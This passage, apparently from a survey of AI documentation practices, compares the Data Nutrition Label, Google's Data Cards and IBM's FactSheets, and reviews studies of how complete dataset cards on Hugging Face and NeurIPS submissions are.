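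Now suppose the clinic has only the last census. Since then, the share of Black residents has fallen by 20 points in area A and risen by 20 points in area E. With the older figures, the products add up to only −80 and the correlation is −0.31. The clinic might well decide that online booking is harmless and keep it.

An up-to-date census can mislead too, because it counts residents, not patients. If the clinic's patients in area E are mostly white students from a nearby college, the strong correlation is weak evidence about the people in the dataset. The problem is more serious in Dollars for Docs, which lists doctors' business addresses. The census figures therefore describe whoever lives near the office, who may be neither the doctors nor their patients. None of the 18 columns on the label contains a zip code, so a reader can't repeat the comparison from the labelled table.

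Holland and colleagues acknowledge that a poor choice of ground truth could make the comparison "futile or even harmful". They suggest labeling the reference datasets too, so that the clinic could at least see how old its census was. They also accept that the module may miss proxies nobody has thought of. It can test a column against race only if someone supplies data on race, and correlating single columns will not detect several weak proxies that together identify a group. When the module does find a proxy, the clinic still has to decide whether the column predicts missed appointments well enough to justify the risk.

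### Why the label moved to use cases and alerts

After 2018 the team asked dataset owners, data scientists, analysts and product managers what they thought of the prototype. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) describes their answers and the redesign that followed, which the team first previewed in late 2020. People usually came to a dataset with a business or research question and wanted to know about problems in the data that affected that question; they rarely browsed out of general interest. Many wanted to deal with those problems properly but lacked the time, the expertise or a suitable tool. A single static label could not serve all of them, because people use the same data in too many ways.

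The second generation of the label is therefore organized around the consumer's intended use. Its web page has one pane for an overview, one for use cases and alerts, and one for more detailed written information. One of the first datasets to get such a label was ISIC 2018, a collection of skin lesion images that includes melanomas. A developer who opens the label selects a use case and then a more specific task, such as diagnosing a lesion from an image. The page then displays the alerts the label's creator has linked to that choice. Other early labels covered state-level Covid-19 figures and evictions in New York City.

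An alert is a short notice about an issue or restriction that might not be obvious to someone new to the data. If it particularly concerns a certain community, such as people of one race or gender, it also carries a "Potential for Harm" tag. The alert's colour shows whether there is a known way to deal with the issue. In the Data Nutrition Project's guide to the label, missing data is red, because there is no known remedy, and a restriction on use is yellow, because the consumer can follow the licence. Green marks background information that calls for no action. *The Data Nutrition Project*, a case study of the label, divides the scale a little differently, into issues that a consumer can, cannot or might be able to mitigate.

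The colours are easy to misread because most people will take red to mean serious. A red alert may concern a few blanks in a column the developer doesn't need, while a yellow one may concern a licence that rules out the whole project. Treating missing data as beyond remedy is also too pessimistic, since whether it has a remedy often depends on whether someone has explained why it is missing. In MIMIC-IV, for example, a consumer who knows when each ward got its barcode scanners can leave out the patients from before then.

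The overview pane has nine badges, small icons that show facts a consumer might want at a glance. Five are yes-or-no badges, including whether the data has had an ethical review and whether it is about people. The others show the licence, the type of funder, how often the data is updated and whether it comes from one source or several. Consumers can use the badges to rule out a dataset quickly, but they can't learn from a "yes" for quality review what the reviewers found.

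In this redesign, Chmielinski and colleagues set aside the quantitative modules in favour of written context, though they expected to bring some back. They took many questions in the third pane from *Datasheets for Datasets*, and the answers automatically generate many of the green notices. Software still selects which notices to display, but it no longer examines the data for problems. People identify the alerts and use cases, and for the first labels the project team did this with the datasets' owners.

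The change did widen the kinds of data a label could cover. For example, a dermatologist can write an alert about a melanoma photograph, which the prototype could not have summarised.

### The third generation

The current label dates from 2022. On its home page, the Data Nutrition Project says it redesigned the label around a common situation, in which a data scientist is looking for a dataset for a particular purpose. The label describes the dataset's intended use, other known uses, and how the data was cleaned and managed. It also covers ethical and technical reviews, subpopulations, and possible risks or limitations.

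Consumer Reports' *Data Nutrition Project* shows the layout on a dataset of New York tax bills. A bar along the top describes the label itself, and metadata runs down the left side. On the right, a "Use Case Matrix" sits above a list of "Inference Risks". The consumer can see intended uses, high-risk uses and the badges on the same page. The project planned to launch this version in early 2023 with a test version of a new label maker.

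The new label maker has little in common with the 2018 tool except its name. According to Data x Direction's *Data Tools*, a guide for data teams, the user answers 51 questions and the tool produces a label from the answers. This is similar work to filling in a datasheet, which has 57 questions. *Data Tools* warns that relying on so much human judgement can make labels inconsistent, and that the labels suit structured data better than text, images or sensor readings.

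The home page still lists unusual distributions, missing data and comparisons with "ground truth" datasets among the things labels are meant to highlight. None of these is in the page's list of what third-generation labels contain, although a label's author could presumably mention them under risks.

For a fee, the project also works with companies to build "certified" labels for proprietary datasets. Certification suggests an outside check, which datasheets lack, but according to the same page, the team is still refining how it validates labels.

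There is no sign that the label changed in 2025 or 2026. The newest publication on the home page is from 2024, and the page presents the 2022 version as the latest. Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *The Data Nutrition Project* (2022), last modified in April 2025, lists the project as active but mentions no new generation of the label.

### What software can find and what someone has to explain

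Software is good at finding what a curator overlooked or never recorded. It would have found the thousands of duplicated books in BookCorpus without anyone suspecting them. Skin tone in medical images is harder to check, because someone has to realise that it matters before writing a program to measure it. The common collections do not record patients' skin tone, but researchers can estimate it from the colour of the healthy skin around each lesion. *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing* (2026) does this for several collections and finds that darker skin is severely underrepresented, including in ISIC 2020, another dataset that the Data Nutrition Project chose to label.

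Other facts about a dataset can't be computed from its values, such as whether the doctors in a table of payments knew that a newsroom would publish it, or whether the licence allows commercial use. Even a correct statistic may need explanation. The Dollars for Docs label gives a mean of $134.21 per row, which may differ from the average payment. According to the label's written description, one payment can relate to as many as five products, and ProPublica gave each product its own row. Up to 233 of the 500 rows may come from payments that relate to more than one product. If each of these rows repeats the full amount, adding up the column counts some money more than once, which would also distort the comparison with the census. The label doesn't make clear whether ProPublica repeated the amounts or divided them, so a careful consumer would have to ask.

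In 2023 the Data Nutrition Project advised the Centre for Humanitarian Data, which runs a large platform for sharing data about crises. The project concluded that computed measures are easier to produce for thousands of datasets, while written descriptions capture more of the context but take time and knowledge of the field. It thought the platform's staff could define what good documentation should include, but could not write it themselves for every country and type of crisis.

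The project's prototype for the platform was a score showing how much information about a dataset was available, without grading that information. Software could probably calculate much of it. However, a dataset whose curator disclosed serious errors could score higher than a sound dataset with an empty form.

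## Layered summaries for different readers: Data Cards

Google's Data Cards sort information by how much detail a reader wants, whereas the second-generation Nutrition Label sorts its alerts by what a consumer wants to do with the data. A Data Card is a structured summary, usually a few pages long, that a product manager can skim and an engineer can read closely. Pushkarna and colleagues focus on information that can't be learned by inspecting the dataset, such as why its makers left some people out.

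### Who reads a card

People who wrote cards usually wrote for one kind of reader, an expert who had already worked with similar datasets. Pushkarna and colleagues found that few actual readers fit this description, so they divided everyone with an interest in a dataset into producers, agents and users.

Producers create the dataset or its documentation. The term roughly matches "curator", but it also covers hired labellers and the people who supplied the data. Agents are people (not software) who read the card and can decide whether and how they or others will use the dataset. They include consumers, as well as lawyers, policy experts and ethics reviewers who may never open the data. Users are people who use a product that relies on a model trained on the dataset, such as someone translating a web page.

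Data Cards are for agents, who may not understand every technical term but can usually ask a colleague who does. Users generally can't, and they need explanations and controls inside the product, so Pushkarna and colleagues recommend separate documents for them. The typology counts the people described in the data as a source of data among the producers and as contributors among the users, but not as readers of the card. A patient who wanted to know what a hospital had released about her would need another document, or help from a community representative, who counts as an agent.

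The choice of reader also affects who makes the decision. In a group of experts and non-experts, the person who understands the dataset best tends to decide for everyone, especially if the matter is urgent. If only the engineer can follow the card, the ethics reviewer may never raise an objection. Participants in the Google studies complained that documents meant to provide transparency were opaque.

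### Blocks, rows and levels of question

The smallest unit of a card is a block. In the template, each block has a title, a question, instructions and a space for the answer, which may be text, a choice from a list, a table, a chart or code. Once the curator has answered, usually only the title and answer remain. Related blocks sit side by side in a row, and rows make up sections such as "Dataset Overview". The answers in a row become more detailed from left to right, or from right to left in a card written in Arabic. This lets a reader in a hurry read only the first column and a specialist read a full row.

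Curators write questions for a new topic at three levels of detail, which Pushkarna and colleagues name after optical instruments. Their example topic is sensitive human attributes, such as gender, age or religion.

| Level | Question about sensitive attributes | Usual form of answer | What readers can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope | Which of these attributes does the dataset contain? | Ticks in a list | Search a large collection of cards, or skip what doesn't apply |
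| Periscope | Did the team collect each one on purpose, or could someone infer it from other data? | A short description or table | Judge quickly whether the dataset suits a task |
| Microscope | Why does the dataset include these attributes, and how might that affect its use? | Paragraphs with links | Assess risks and plan how to reduce them |

The middle question is useful for a collection of voice recordings, for example. Even if nobody wrote down the speakers' ages, a listener can often guess them, and a model could too.

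Telescopic questions are the easiest to answer and the least informative. Microscopic questions are the hardest because the curator has to describe decisions that the team may never have written down. Public repositories have a similar imbalance. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that most of the datasets examined came with the number of instances, but none came with an analysis of possible impacts on the people described. Software can often produce periscopic answers, such as counts and statistical summaries, more accurately than a person. Readers firmly opposed automating answers that contain assumptions or reasons.

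The usefulness of the telescopic level depends on its list of choices. Pushkarna and colleagues list 12 sensitive attributes, but the template on the website of Google Research's *The Data Cards Playbook* lists only seven, omitting race, ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and disability. A curator can still type any of these under "Others", but has no reminder to, and someone filtering cards by the standard choices would miss anything entered that way.

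### Thirty-one themes and five stages

While writing cards with teams at Google, Pushkarna and colleagues merged questions that kept recurring into a general template with 31 themes. They fall into roughly seven groups:

| Group | Themes |
|---|---|
| Ownership and rules (5) | Publishers, funding, access, retention and deletion, legal compliance |
| Contents (6) | Type and format of the data, features, missing attributes, typical and unusual examples, statistics, known patterns such as skews |
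| How the team made it (8) | Original sources, collection, cleaning and processing, rating, labelling, rules for settling labellers' disagreements, validation, technical infrastructure |
| Purpose and use (5) | Motivation, intended applications, safety and limitations, use with other datasets, past uses and results |
| People and fairness (2) | Social, cultural or economic representation, fairness evaluations |
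| Change (3) | Updates, maintenance status and version, differences between versions |
| Help for the reader (2) | Definitions of technical terms, specialist knowledge required |

Much of this overlaps with the datasheet. The last group is mostly new and suits a document that a lawyer may read. The themes on change fit a stated principle that cards should be able to describe datasets "live or static".

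No fixed list can anticipate every dataset, and some topics matter at several points in a dataset's life. Pushkarna and colleagues therefore devised OFTEn, a grid for finding questions that a template lacks. The name abbreviates five stages: origins, factuals, transformations, experience and "n=1", meaning a single example. The curator takes one topic and asks who, what, when, where, why and how at each stage. Their worked example is consent:

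| Stage | What it covers | Some questions about consent |
|---|---|---|
| Origins | Planning, design decisions and sources | Who set the terms, and when do they expire? |
| Factuals | Counts and other measurable facts | How many data points came with consent? What happened if someone withdrew it? |
| Transformations | Filtering, cleaning and labelling | Which changes to the data do the terms permit? |
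| Experience | Use in tests, research or products | Who may use the dataset, and when must the team ask people again? |
| n=1 | A concrete example | What does the consent form look like? |

A curator who thinks about consent only during collection, where the datasheet puts it, could overlook an expiry date years after release. The "experience" stage also gives the card a place for consumers' findings, such as a model's unexpectedly poor performance. Curators can use the same grid to check a finished card for gaps.

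### Two years of development at one company

Over 24 months, Pushkarna and colleagues helped 12 teams write 22 cards for datasets that included images, text, tables, video and audio. The teams ranged from four to more than 20 members. Nine people from outside the company, in fields such as law, policy and academia, annotated printed drafts.

They then surveyed 191 staff about the relative importance of the 31 themes, using MaxDiff, a method in which people see a few items at a time and pick the most and least important. Forcing a choice helps because people who rate each item separately tend to call everything important. The answers varied with the respondent's job and the type of data, but the paper omits the ranking, so other organisations cannot use it to decide which blocks to drop.

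Another study brought together 30 experts from 16 teams over three days. They could not name any exemplary documentation, but they quickly gave "excellent" examples of bad documentation. Pushkarna and colleagues concluded that people needed explicit criteria for judging documentation, separate from their opinion of the dataset.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a single company, where the teams could get help from the cards' designers. It is decent evidence that engineers can write cards with expert help, but much weaker evidence that readers choose better datasets as a result. The paper describes its support for the cards' effectiveness as "qualitative and anecdotal" and calls for studies across several industries.

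### A card for translated biographies

In one of the paper's case studies, a team of software engineers and a product manager noticed that some models were using people's names to classify their gender. Earlier training datasets had too few names from outside America, and model developers had been making assumptions about what the datasets contained. The team decided to build a more geographically diverse dataset from Wikipedia biographies for testing translation software.

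The test covers how software translates gender when the clue is in another sentence. *Translated Wikipedia Biographies* (Austermann, Linch et al., 2021) explains that software translating one sentence at a time may miss a clue in an earlier one. For example, Spanish speakers often leave out the subject pronoun, so a translator may have to look back to find out whether the English needs "he" or "she".

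The finished card contains all three levels of detail. Under human attributes, Austermann and colleagues list perceived gender and geography. They then give the counts: 63 biographies of people perceived as masculine, 63 of people perceived as feminine, and 12 articles about rock bands and sports teams, chosen from a pool of 2,000. In the longer answers, they explain that they inferred gender from words such as "she", "son" or "father" in each article, and that they left out non-binary people because they could not find enough biographies to reflect that community accurately.

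This explanation is useful but incomplete, because the card omits both the number they found and the number they would have needed. A consumer can still learn from it that a good score on this test is not evidence that software can translate a biography of someone who uses the pronoun "they".

The entry on sampling criteria is also easy to misread. It states that the team discarded people from "countries that had at least 3 entities", which presumably means that the team stopped adding people from a country once that country had three. Taken literally, the rule would leave no country with three biographies. To see the problem, a reader has to compare the rule with the percentages elsewhere in the card, which imply that nine countries, including India and Canada, have three.

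Writing the card took about 20 hours, and discussing it led the team to change the dataset. Experts pointed out that gender was difficult to establish from the articles, so the team adopted perceived gender, with the labels "masculine", "feminine" and "neutral". (The data files still use "Female" and "Male".) The team also rethought other design decisions, which lengthened the project, and said such feedback would have been useful at the design stage. Pushkarna and colleagues credit the card with making the dataset more principled. They may be right, but the experts might have raised the same point in any design review, and there was no comparison with a team that held a review without a card.

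### Copied cards and copied errors

Pushkarna and colleagues worked with more than 18 producers to see how people wrote and maintained cards, then interviewed ten people to check these observations. Curators often ignored the blank template and instead edited a copy of a finished card for a similar dataset. This was quicker, but answers from the old card stayed in the new one even where they were false for the new dataset, and any error in the original spread to its copies.

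Suppose a team documents its photographs of shops in Paris and writes that trained employees labelled them. Another team reuses the card for its photographs of shops in Lagos, which an outside contractor labelled. It changes the title, the location and the number of images but forgets to update the answer about who labelled them. A reader would have asked about an empty block but has no reason to doubt the leftover answer, which is clear, detailed and on topic.

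Curators who copied existing cards also altered the template, deleting blocks that didn't apply to their data and rewording others to suit it. Anyone who later copied such a card never saw the deleted questions, even those that applied to their own data. The cards gradually became harder to compare, and making them match an updated template took a lot of work.

Curators also tended to write "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer, so readers couldn't tell whether a question was irrelevant or the curator didn't know. Workshop participants had said that "known unknowns" mattered as much to their decisions as known facts. Teams that wrote several cards got better at describing exactly what they were uncertain about.

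Pushkarna and colleagues don't report how many cards contained copied errors, so the size of the problem is unclear. The software may have been part of the cause, since the templates were Google Docs, which anyone can duplicate easily. Pushkarna and Zaldivar (2022), in *The Data Cards Playbook*, announced a tool that builds an interactive card from a text file, but text files are just as easy to copy. Google Research's *telemetry at scale*, a guide for organisations with many cards, includes a measure that compares the number of cards with the number of edits to the template. This could reveal reworded questions, but not false answers to unchanged questions.

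### How reviewers rate a card

At first, two reviewers commented freely on each new card. They did the kinds of jobs that agents do and knew either the subject or how to handle data, but they had not seen the dataset before. Their comments were mostly observations and guesses, which gave the curator little to act on. For example, one reviewer thought that most readers would understand the first two applications listed but was "not sure about" another.

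Pushkarna and colleagues then collected 98 concepts that people at the company used to assess datasets and documentation. They set aside 21 about usability and user experience, sorted the rest into 20 clusters, and grouped these under five dimensions:

- Accountability: whether the producers take responsibility for their decisions and explain them.
- Utility or use: whether readers can tell if the dataset suits their task.
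- Quality: whether the card summarises the dataset's rigour, integrity and completeness in a way that many readers can understand.
- Impact or consequences of use: whether readers know what good and bad results to expect.
- Risk and recommendations: whether readers learn about known risks and get enough information to weigh the alternatives.

Reviewers grade each dimension from "poor" to "outstanding", give evidence for the grade and recommend improvements. The form in Google Research's *Dimensions Rubric* allows five minutes per dimension. One reviewer graded a card "average" for utility because it gave the dataset's purpose as evaluating a particular model without explaining what that model did. The reviewer recommended adding this explanation and more examples of suitable uses. A curator could make both changes in an afternoon.

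Reviewers found it easier to give practical feedback this way, and several felt more confident in their assessments, though those assessments weren't necessarily more accurate. A reviewer who has never seen the dataset can notice a missing explanation but would probably accept the false answer about labellers in Lagos. The quality dimension also has the same difficulty as the Data Nutrition Project's prototype score, since a good card can describe bad data. In practice, it is hard to judge the card separately from the data. Reviewers of an image dataset, for example, couldn't tell whether its many "unknown" age labels were acceptable. A later scoring scheme in *AI Data Development* (2025) avoids some of this difficulty by grading documentation by topic, such as collection or composition, instead of by the judgement a reader has to make.

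### How a card differs from a datasheet

Pushkarna and colleagues call datasheets "longer-form" documentation and present cards as a complement to them. Like a datasheet, a card informs the dataset's consumers, but it is also meant to help people with different jobs discuss the dataset, each using the parts relevant to their own decision. Comparison also matters more for cards, because a large company may have hundreds of them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes the two more sharply, with datasheets accompanying every dataset and data cards serving as "team-facing documentation". But Google also publishes cards for outsiders, including the one for the translated biographies.

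Finished cards are much shorter than the blank template. The biographies card fills three pages in the paper and the card for the image dataset fills five, while the template takes up 30 pages of the published version. Curators shorten the template by skipping sections that don't apply, summarising, and linking to longer documents. A short card may therefore mean that the dataset is simple, or that the curator deleted the difficult questions.

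Some teams used cards for more than describing datasets. Pushkarna and Zaldivar report that a data operations team at Google used its template to track work, gather details from labelling contractors and manage approvals, from the first request for a dataset until the handover. Other organisations, including Hugging Face, adopted similar forms. Google Research now describes its 2022 guidance as "one historical example" that may not reflect current approaches to Data Cards.

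## Suppliers' declarations for whole AI services: FactSheets

Datasheets, Nutrition Labels and Data Cards describe datasets, but many companies that use AI never handle a dataset. They rent a service instead, such as one that transcribes recorded speech. The customer's software sends a recording to the supplier through an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that lets one program use another, and gets a transcript back. The supplier fills in a FactSheet describing the whole service so that customers can judge whether it suits their purpose.

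### Why document the service

One service can contain many models, each trained on several datasets. Arnold and colleagues give the example of a speech-to-speech translation service, which needs one model to recognise the words, another to translate them and a third to produce the voice. A customer could read a datasheet for every training dataset and still not know how often the service mistranslates.

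Customers also tend to know less about machine learning than suppliers do, because data scientists usually build the service and software developers usually connect it to products. Arnold and colleagues wanted a standard document that these developers could use without special training, much as shoppers use the Energy Star label on American appliances.

Their remaining argument is that a service can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. Suppose a clinic uses the speech translator. The translation model did well in tests on carefully edited text, and the speech recogniser passed its own test because it only rarely drops the word "not". Together they could turn a warning against a medicine into advice to take it, worded so fluently that the patient has no reason to doubt it. An unreliable model may also be safe in a service where a person checks every output. Only a test of the complete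 service would reveal either case.

### Five groups of questions

The proposed form has about 40 main questions, most of them with follow-ups.

| Group | Main questions | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Statement of purpose | 11 | "What is the intended use of the service output?" Which algorithms does the service rely on? |
| Basic performance | 5 | "Which datasets was the service tested on?" Did any third party test it? |
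| Safety | 11 | "Are the service outputs explainable and/or interpretable?" Can people who are harmed seek redress? |
| Security | 5 | "How could this service be attacked or abused?" "How are you securing user or usage data?" |
| Lineage | 8 | "How were the models trained?" "When were the models last updated?" |

Lineage here means the history of the service's data and models, which an auditor would need after an accident. Safety covers unintended harm, including unfair treatment and declining accuracy, while security covers deliberate attacks.

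A supplier may answer "N/A" or "Proprietary". Arnold and colleagues accept, for example, that a company selling fraud detection to health insurers may want to hide its algorithm from competitors. They still expect the company to name the general type of algorithm and provide sample outputs with explanations, but the form does not enforce this.

### What the supplier reports about data

Most of the questions about data come under performance, safety and lineage. The supplier lists the datasets used for training and testing, links to any that are public, and attaches their datasheets. If a training dataset has no datasheet, the supplier should answer the relevant datasheet questions. It also explains whether the data was made for this purpose or adapted from another, what further processing it did, and whether any is synthetic.

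For each dataset, the supplier reports whether anyone checked it for bias, how, and with what results. If the supplier tried to correct a bias, it gives the measurements from before and after, along with any effect on the service's other results, since a correction that helps one group can lower overall accuracy.

The supplier also answers questions about dataset shift. It estimates how well the service will perform on data unlike its training data and explains how it monitors for a decline in performance. It also reports whether the service can detect that a customer's data differs from the training data and alert the customer. A datasheet can't provide this information because it depends on the model and on the data each customer sends.

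This arrangement makes the FactSheet depend on documents from other organisations. When a supplier gets data or models from another organisation, Arnold and colleagues would like that organisation to provide its own FactSheet. They expect commercial pressure to make this happen, as when a retailer makes demands of its manufacturers. But many training datasets are free to download, and a supplier has little commercial leverage over a university that gave its data away.

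### A worked example: fingerprint verification

Arnold and colleagues completed the form for two fictitious services. One belongs to Raj Kumar Biometrics Services, which sells fingerprint checking to makers of electronic locks. An employee enters an identification number and touches a sensor. The lock sends the number and fingerprint to the service, which reports whether they match.

The supplier tested the service on FVC2002 DB1, a public collection of fingerprints. A system like this has a threshold for how similar two prints must be, and a stricter threshold keeps out more impostors but also refuses more legitimate users. At one threshold, both error rates are 3.7%. With a threshold that admits one impostor in 100, the service refuses 6.0% of legitimate attempts, and with one that admits none, it refuses 12.4%. At a call centre where staff touch the sensor 1,000 times a day, the stricter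 of these two thresholds would raise the number of wrongful refusals from 60 a day to 124. The supplier doesn't reveal which threshold the service uses, so the lock maker can't tell which figure applies.

The supplier also omits the refusal rate when one impostor in 1,000 gets in, although it states that it used all the measures from the FVC2002 benchmark, which include this one. The rate must lie between 6.0% and 12.4%, and a lock maker might well care about it more than the others.

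Some of the safety answers are very useful. The service performs extremely poorly with a different type of sensor. It also works less well for children and for people with a history of manual labour, whose hands often have cuts, so a construction company could rule it out.

The answers about data are much weaker. Asked whether it had checked each dataset for bias, the supplier says it tried the service on its own employees and other office workers in the building and saw no systematic differences. This tests the service rather than the datasets, and a test on office workers is poorly suited to detecting the problem with manual labourers. The training data came from public fingerprint databases on the internet, and the supplier "did not do any further due diligence" on them. None has a datasheet, and the supplier writes "No" instead of answering the datasheet questions itself.

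The supplier also answers "Proprietary" when asked how it monitors declining performance and when it last updated the models. The second answer leaves out little, because the supplier has already given April 2010 as the date of the current algorithm.

These gaps show that a supplier can fill in every field and still leave out most of what a customer needs to know about the data. They are not evidence of how companies would behave, because Arnold and colleagues expected real suppliers to answer in much more detail.

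### Declarations and certificates

FactSheets are modeled on the supplier's declaration of conformity, which is usually based on the company's own tests, while a certificate requires tests by an independent body. Under American law, manufacturers can often declare for themselves that a consumer product meets the safety rules, but a laboratory accepted by the Consumer Product Safety Commission must test children's products.

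Some arrangements fall in between. A company that wants to sell shares in the United States writes its own account of its finances and risks, but the Securities and Exchange Commission examines the draft and expects corrections. Nobody reviews a FactSheet in this way. The supplier reports whether outsiders have tested the service and how they could do so, and in both fictitious examples no outsider has. Raj Kumar would let anyone send test fingerprints through the API. The other supplier, which tracks trending topics on social media, gives full access only to its customers, so everyone else has to rely on the results it publishes once a year.

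Unlike an ordinary declaration, a FactSheet also lacks a standard for the product to meet. Arnold and colleagues point out that AI developers had no agreed way to measure even basic performance. Raj Kumar can report an error rate of 3.7% but can't declare that it is low enough, because nobody has set a limit. A FactSheet is therefore closer to a disclosure than to a declaration of conformity, at least until such standards exist.

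### The case for voluntary adoption

Arnold and colleagues wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first because suppliers and customers still had to agree on the questions. Compulsory outside testing might also hold back a young industry if the requirements turned out to be wrong. They expected customers to favour suppliers who published FactSheets until other suppliers felt obliged to follow. They thought certification might come later, probably only for the highest-stakes uses, regulated businesses and the public sector.

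They also argued that FactSheets could prevent a "market for lemons", a problem the economist George Akerlof described in 1970. Suppose a good transcription service is worth $100 a month to a customer and costs $80 to run, while a poor one is worth $40 and costs $30. If half the services are good and customers can't tell which, they will pay no more than the average value, $70. The good suppliers lose money at that price and leave. Customers then realise that only poor services remain and pay at most $40, although many would have paid $90 for a good one. A FactSheet would let the good supplier show that its service is worth the higher price.

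This works only if the supplier of a poor service can't produce an equally impressive FactSheet. If suppliers choose their own tests, that supplier can report its accuracy on clear studio recordings and look as good as its rival. Arnold and colleagues argue that suppliers should not choose their own metrics and test conditions, because they may pick flattering ones. They wanted standard metrics, defined precisely enough for customers to repeat the tests, and hoped these would make third-party testing unnecessary. Their own form doesn't meet this requirement, since the supplier names its own metrics and briefly justifies them.

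The evidence that customers reward openness is weak. In announcing IBM's plans to sell FactSheet software, Dobrin (2020) cites a survey in which 84% of AI professionals agreed that consumers are more likely to choose a company that is transparent about its AI. IBM commissioned the survey, which did not measure what consumers actually do.

Market pressure seems to have been weak, since seven years after the proposal some of the largest suppliers could leave out basic facts about their models and keep their customers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored companies on what they disclose about their main general-purpose models. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI scored nothing for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Many of the companies publish a model card or technical report, but these generally leave out such facts.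 IBM did better and was one of two companies to disclose benchmarked figures for running its model. However, the index did not count FactSheets, and a company can withhold a model's size while being open about its risks.

Arnold and colleagues mention the counterargument that self-regulation should not stand in the way of legislation, but they do not answer it.

### From declaration to internal record

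IBM's researchers soon moved away from a single list of questions. In *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (2020), Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues describe a procedure for designing FactSheets within an organisation, which they had used for nearly two dozen models. *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (2022) divides the procedure into seven steps. The team learns what the FactSheet's readers need and then designs a template for them. By then, a FactSheet could describe a single model or a complete system.

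*Use cases using the IBM Factsheets* (OECD, 2023) describes how IBM staff documented a model that classifies audio clips. They interviewed the data scientists who had built it, then revised the draft with experts and possible users. This took about a week of work. A tailored template probably suits its readers better, but customers can't easily compare suppliers whose templates differ, and easy comparison was the attraction of the Energy Star label.

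The commercial version relied more on software. In December 2020, Dobrin announced that IBM would add FactSheets to Watson Studio, its software for building models, during 2021. Each company would decide which facts to collect, and the software would record them automatically and produce reports for readers inside and outside the company. Arnold and colleagues had hoped to automate nearly the whole FactSheet. By January 2022, IBM (2022) was promoting the product, now called AI Factsheets, to "validators and approvers", the people who check a model for their company.

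IBM still sells AI Factsheets, but no longer as a separate product. Customers must now use it within watsonx.governance, IBM's software for overseeing AI, according to the version 5.4.0 documentation, *AI Factsheets*. The same page still describes how to install it separately, though IBM stopped supporting that option with version 5.3.0. IBM's release notes for version 5.4.0 list only fixes.

Today's factsheet covers either a model or a prompt template (a reusable set of instructions for a language model). IBM's *Governing assets with watsonx.governance* says the software collects information only about items the customer chooses to track. For a model the customer trained, the factsheet can include the source of the training data and measurements of accuracy, fairness and drift. For a prompt template, IBM's *Viewing a factsheet for a tracked asset* lists the name and provider of the underlying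 language model but no field for that model's training data. If the provider had published that information, the bank would have to attach it as a separate file.

IBM's own illustration uses an imaginary company, Golden Bank, which wants to sell more investment products. The bank's analysts request a model, its data scientists build it and its engineers deploy it, and all of them use factsheets to stay informed. In 2018 the supplier wrote the document for customers, but here the bank writes it mainly for its own use. IBM's *Governing AI models in watsonx.governance* explains that users can also download factsheets and send them to auditors and other interested parties.

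However, outsiders may receive incomplete information. Arnold and colleagues wanted suppliers to add new test results without removing old ones, but in IBM's software each new evaluation overwrites the previous one. An auditor who wanted to know whether a model had failed an earlier test would need a report that someone had saved at the time.

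## What studies of real use have found

A documentation framework helps only if curators fill in the form well and readers act on what they learn. Researchers have often checked whether documents exist and are complete, because a program can count files and empty fields. They have far less often tested whether a document changes what its readers do.

### How many datasets have documentation

The largest count comes from Hugging Face, a website where people share models and datasets. A dataset there can have a "dataset card", a text file with suggested headings. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined the 24,065 datasets on the site on 16 March 2023. Only 7,433, or 31%, had a card with anything in it. Another 6,578 had an empty card, and including these would raise the figure to 58%.

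Documentation is much more common among the datasets that people use. Datasets with a non-empty card received 95% of all downloads, and 82 datasets accounted for 80%. Yang and colleagues think documentation and popularity may be linked. If so, either could cause the other, since a good card may attract users and the owner of a popular dataset has more reason to write one.

Many of the undocumented datasets probably aren't worth much effort to document. The Data Card for Google's translated biographies took about 20 hours to write. At that rate, writing cards for all 16,632 undocumented datasets would have taken about 330,000 hours. The number of datasets on the site was also doubling every 18 weeks.

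Coverage is much higher at NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that asks for documentation with submissions. *Croissant Baker* (2026) reports that 426 of the 497 papers accepted to the conference's 2025 datasets and benchmarks track came with a Croissant file, which describes a dataset in fixed fields that software can read. Most of the other papers had no public link to a dataset. Of the 425 papers with a link, all but two had the file. However, some hosting sites generate Croissant files automatically, so the file may show only that a paper's authors uploaded their data to one of these sites.

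These counts cover public datasets. Companies also train models on internal data that outsiders cannot audit, and what little evidence exists about that data comes from interviews.

### How complete the documents are

Hugging Face's suggested dataset card has five sections: a description, the dataset's structure, its creation, considerations for using it, and additional information such as the licence. Yang and colleagues found that 86% of cards for the 100 most downloaded datasets had text in all five sections, compared with 7.9% of cards for datasets that nobody had downloaded. The test was lenient because their program only checked for text under the exact section titles, so a single sentence in each section would pass. It could also fail a card that covered the same matters under different headings.

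In the 100 most downloaded cards, the description and structure sections made up 70% of the text. The section on considerations, which covers social impact, biases and other limitations, made up 2.1%. (The paper's closing discussion treats this figure as the share of cards that contain the section, which is hard to reconcile with its other results.) When curators did write the section, it averaged 98 words. That is enough to warn that most speakers in a set of recordings are men, but it leaves little room to explain what to do about it.

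*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) reports a closer reading of 321 Hugging Face dataset cards. The description section was at least partly filled in on 68% of cards and the structure section on 67%, compared with 17% for the section on how the dataset was created and 9% for considerations. Only 18% of cards had anything under the heading for who produced the source data. The 2025 study of dataset repositories also found that basic counts were documented more often than possible impacts on people.

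Filled-in sections may still be poor. Yang and colleagues asked five people to rate seven aspects of 150 randomly chosen cards on a scale up to 5. The description scored highest, averaging 2.92, while preprocessing averaged only 1.21 and guidance on use 1.14. The raters' overall scores depended most on how comprehensive a card seemed, and longer cards seemed more comprehensive. However, the raters judged only the cards, so they could not tell whether a long, confident description was true.

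For some topics, papers about datasets are a better source than web pages, depending on where the papers appear. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data for a Fair and Transparent Use* (2024) compares papers in data journals, which publish descriptions of scientific datasets, with 232 dataset papers from the NeurIPS track between 2021 and 2023.

| Topic | Data journal papers that cover it | NeurIPS papers that cover it |
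|---|---|---|
| Limits on generalising from the data | 8.1% | 65.1% |
| Social concerns | 12.4% | 58.4% |
| Maintenance policy | 0.4% | 53.9% |
| Context of the speech (language datasets only) | 17.2% | 72.2% |

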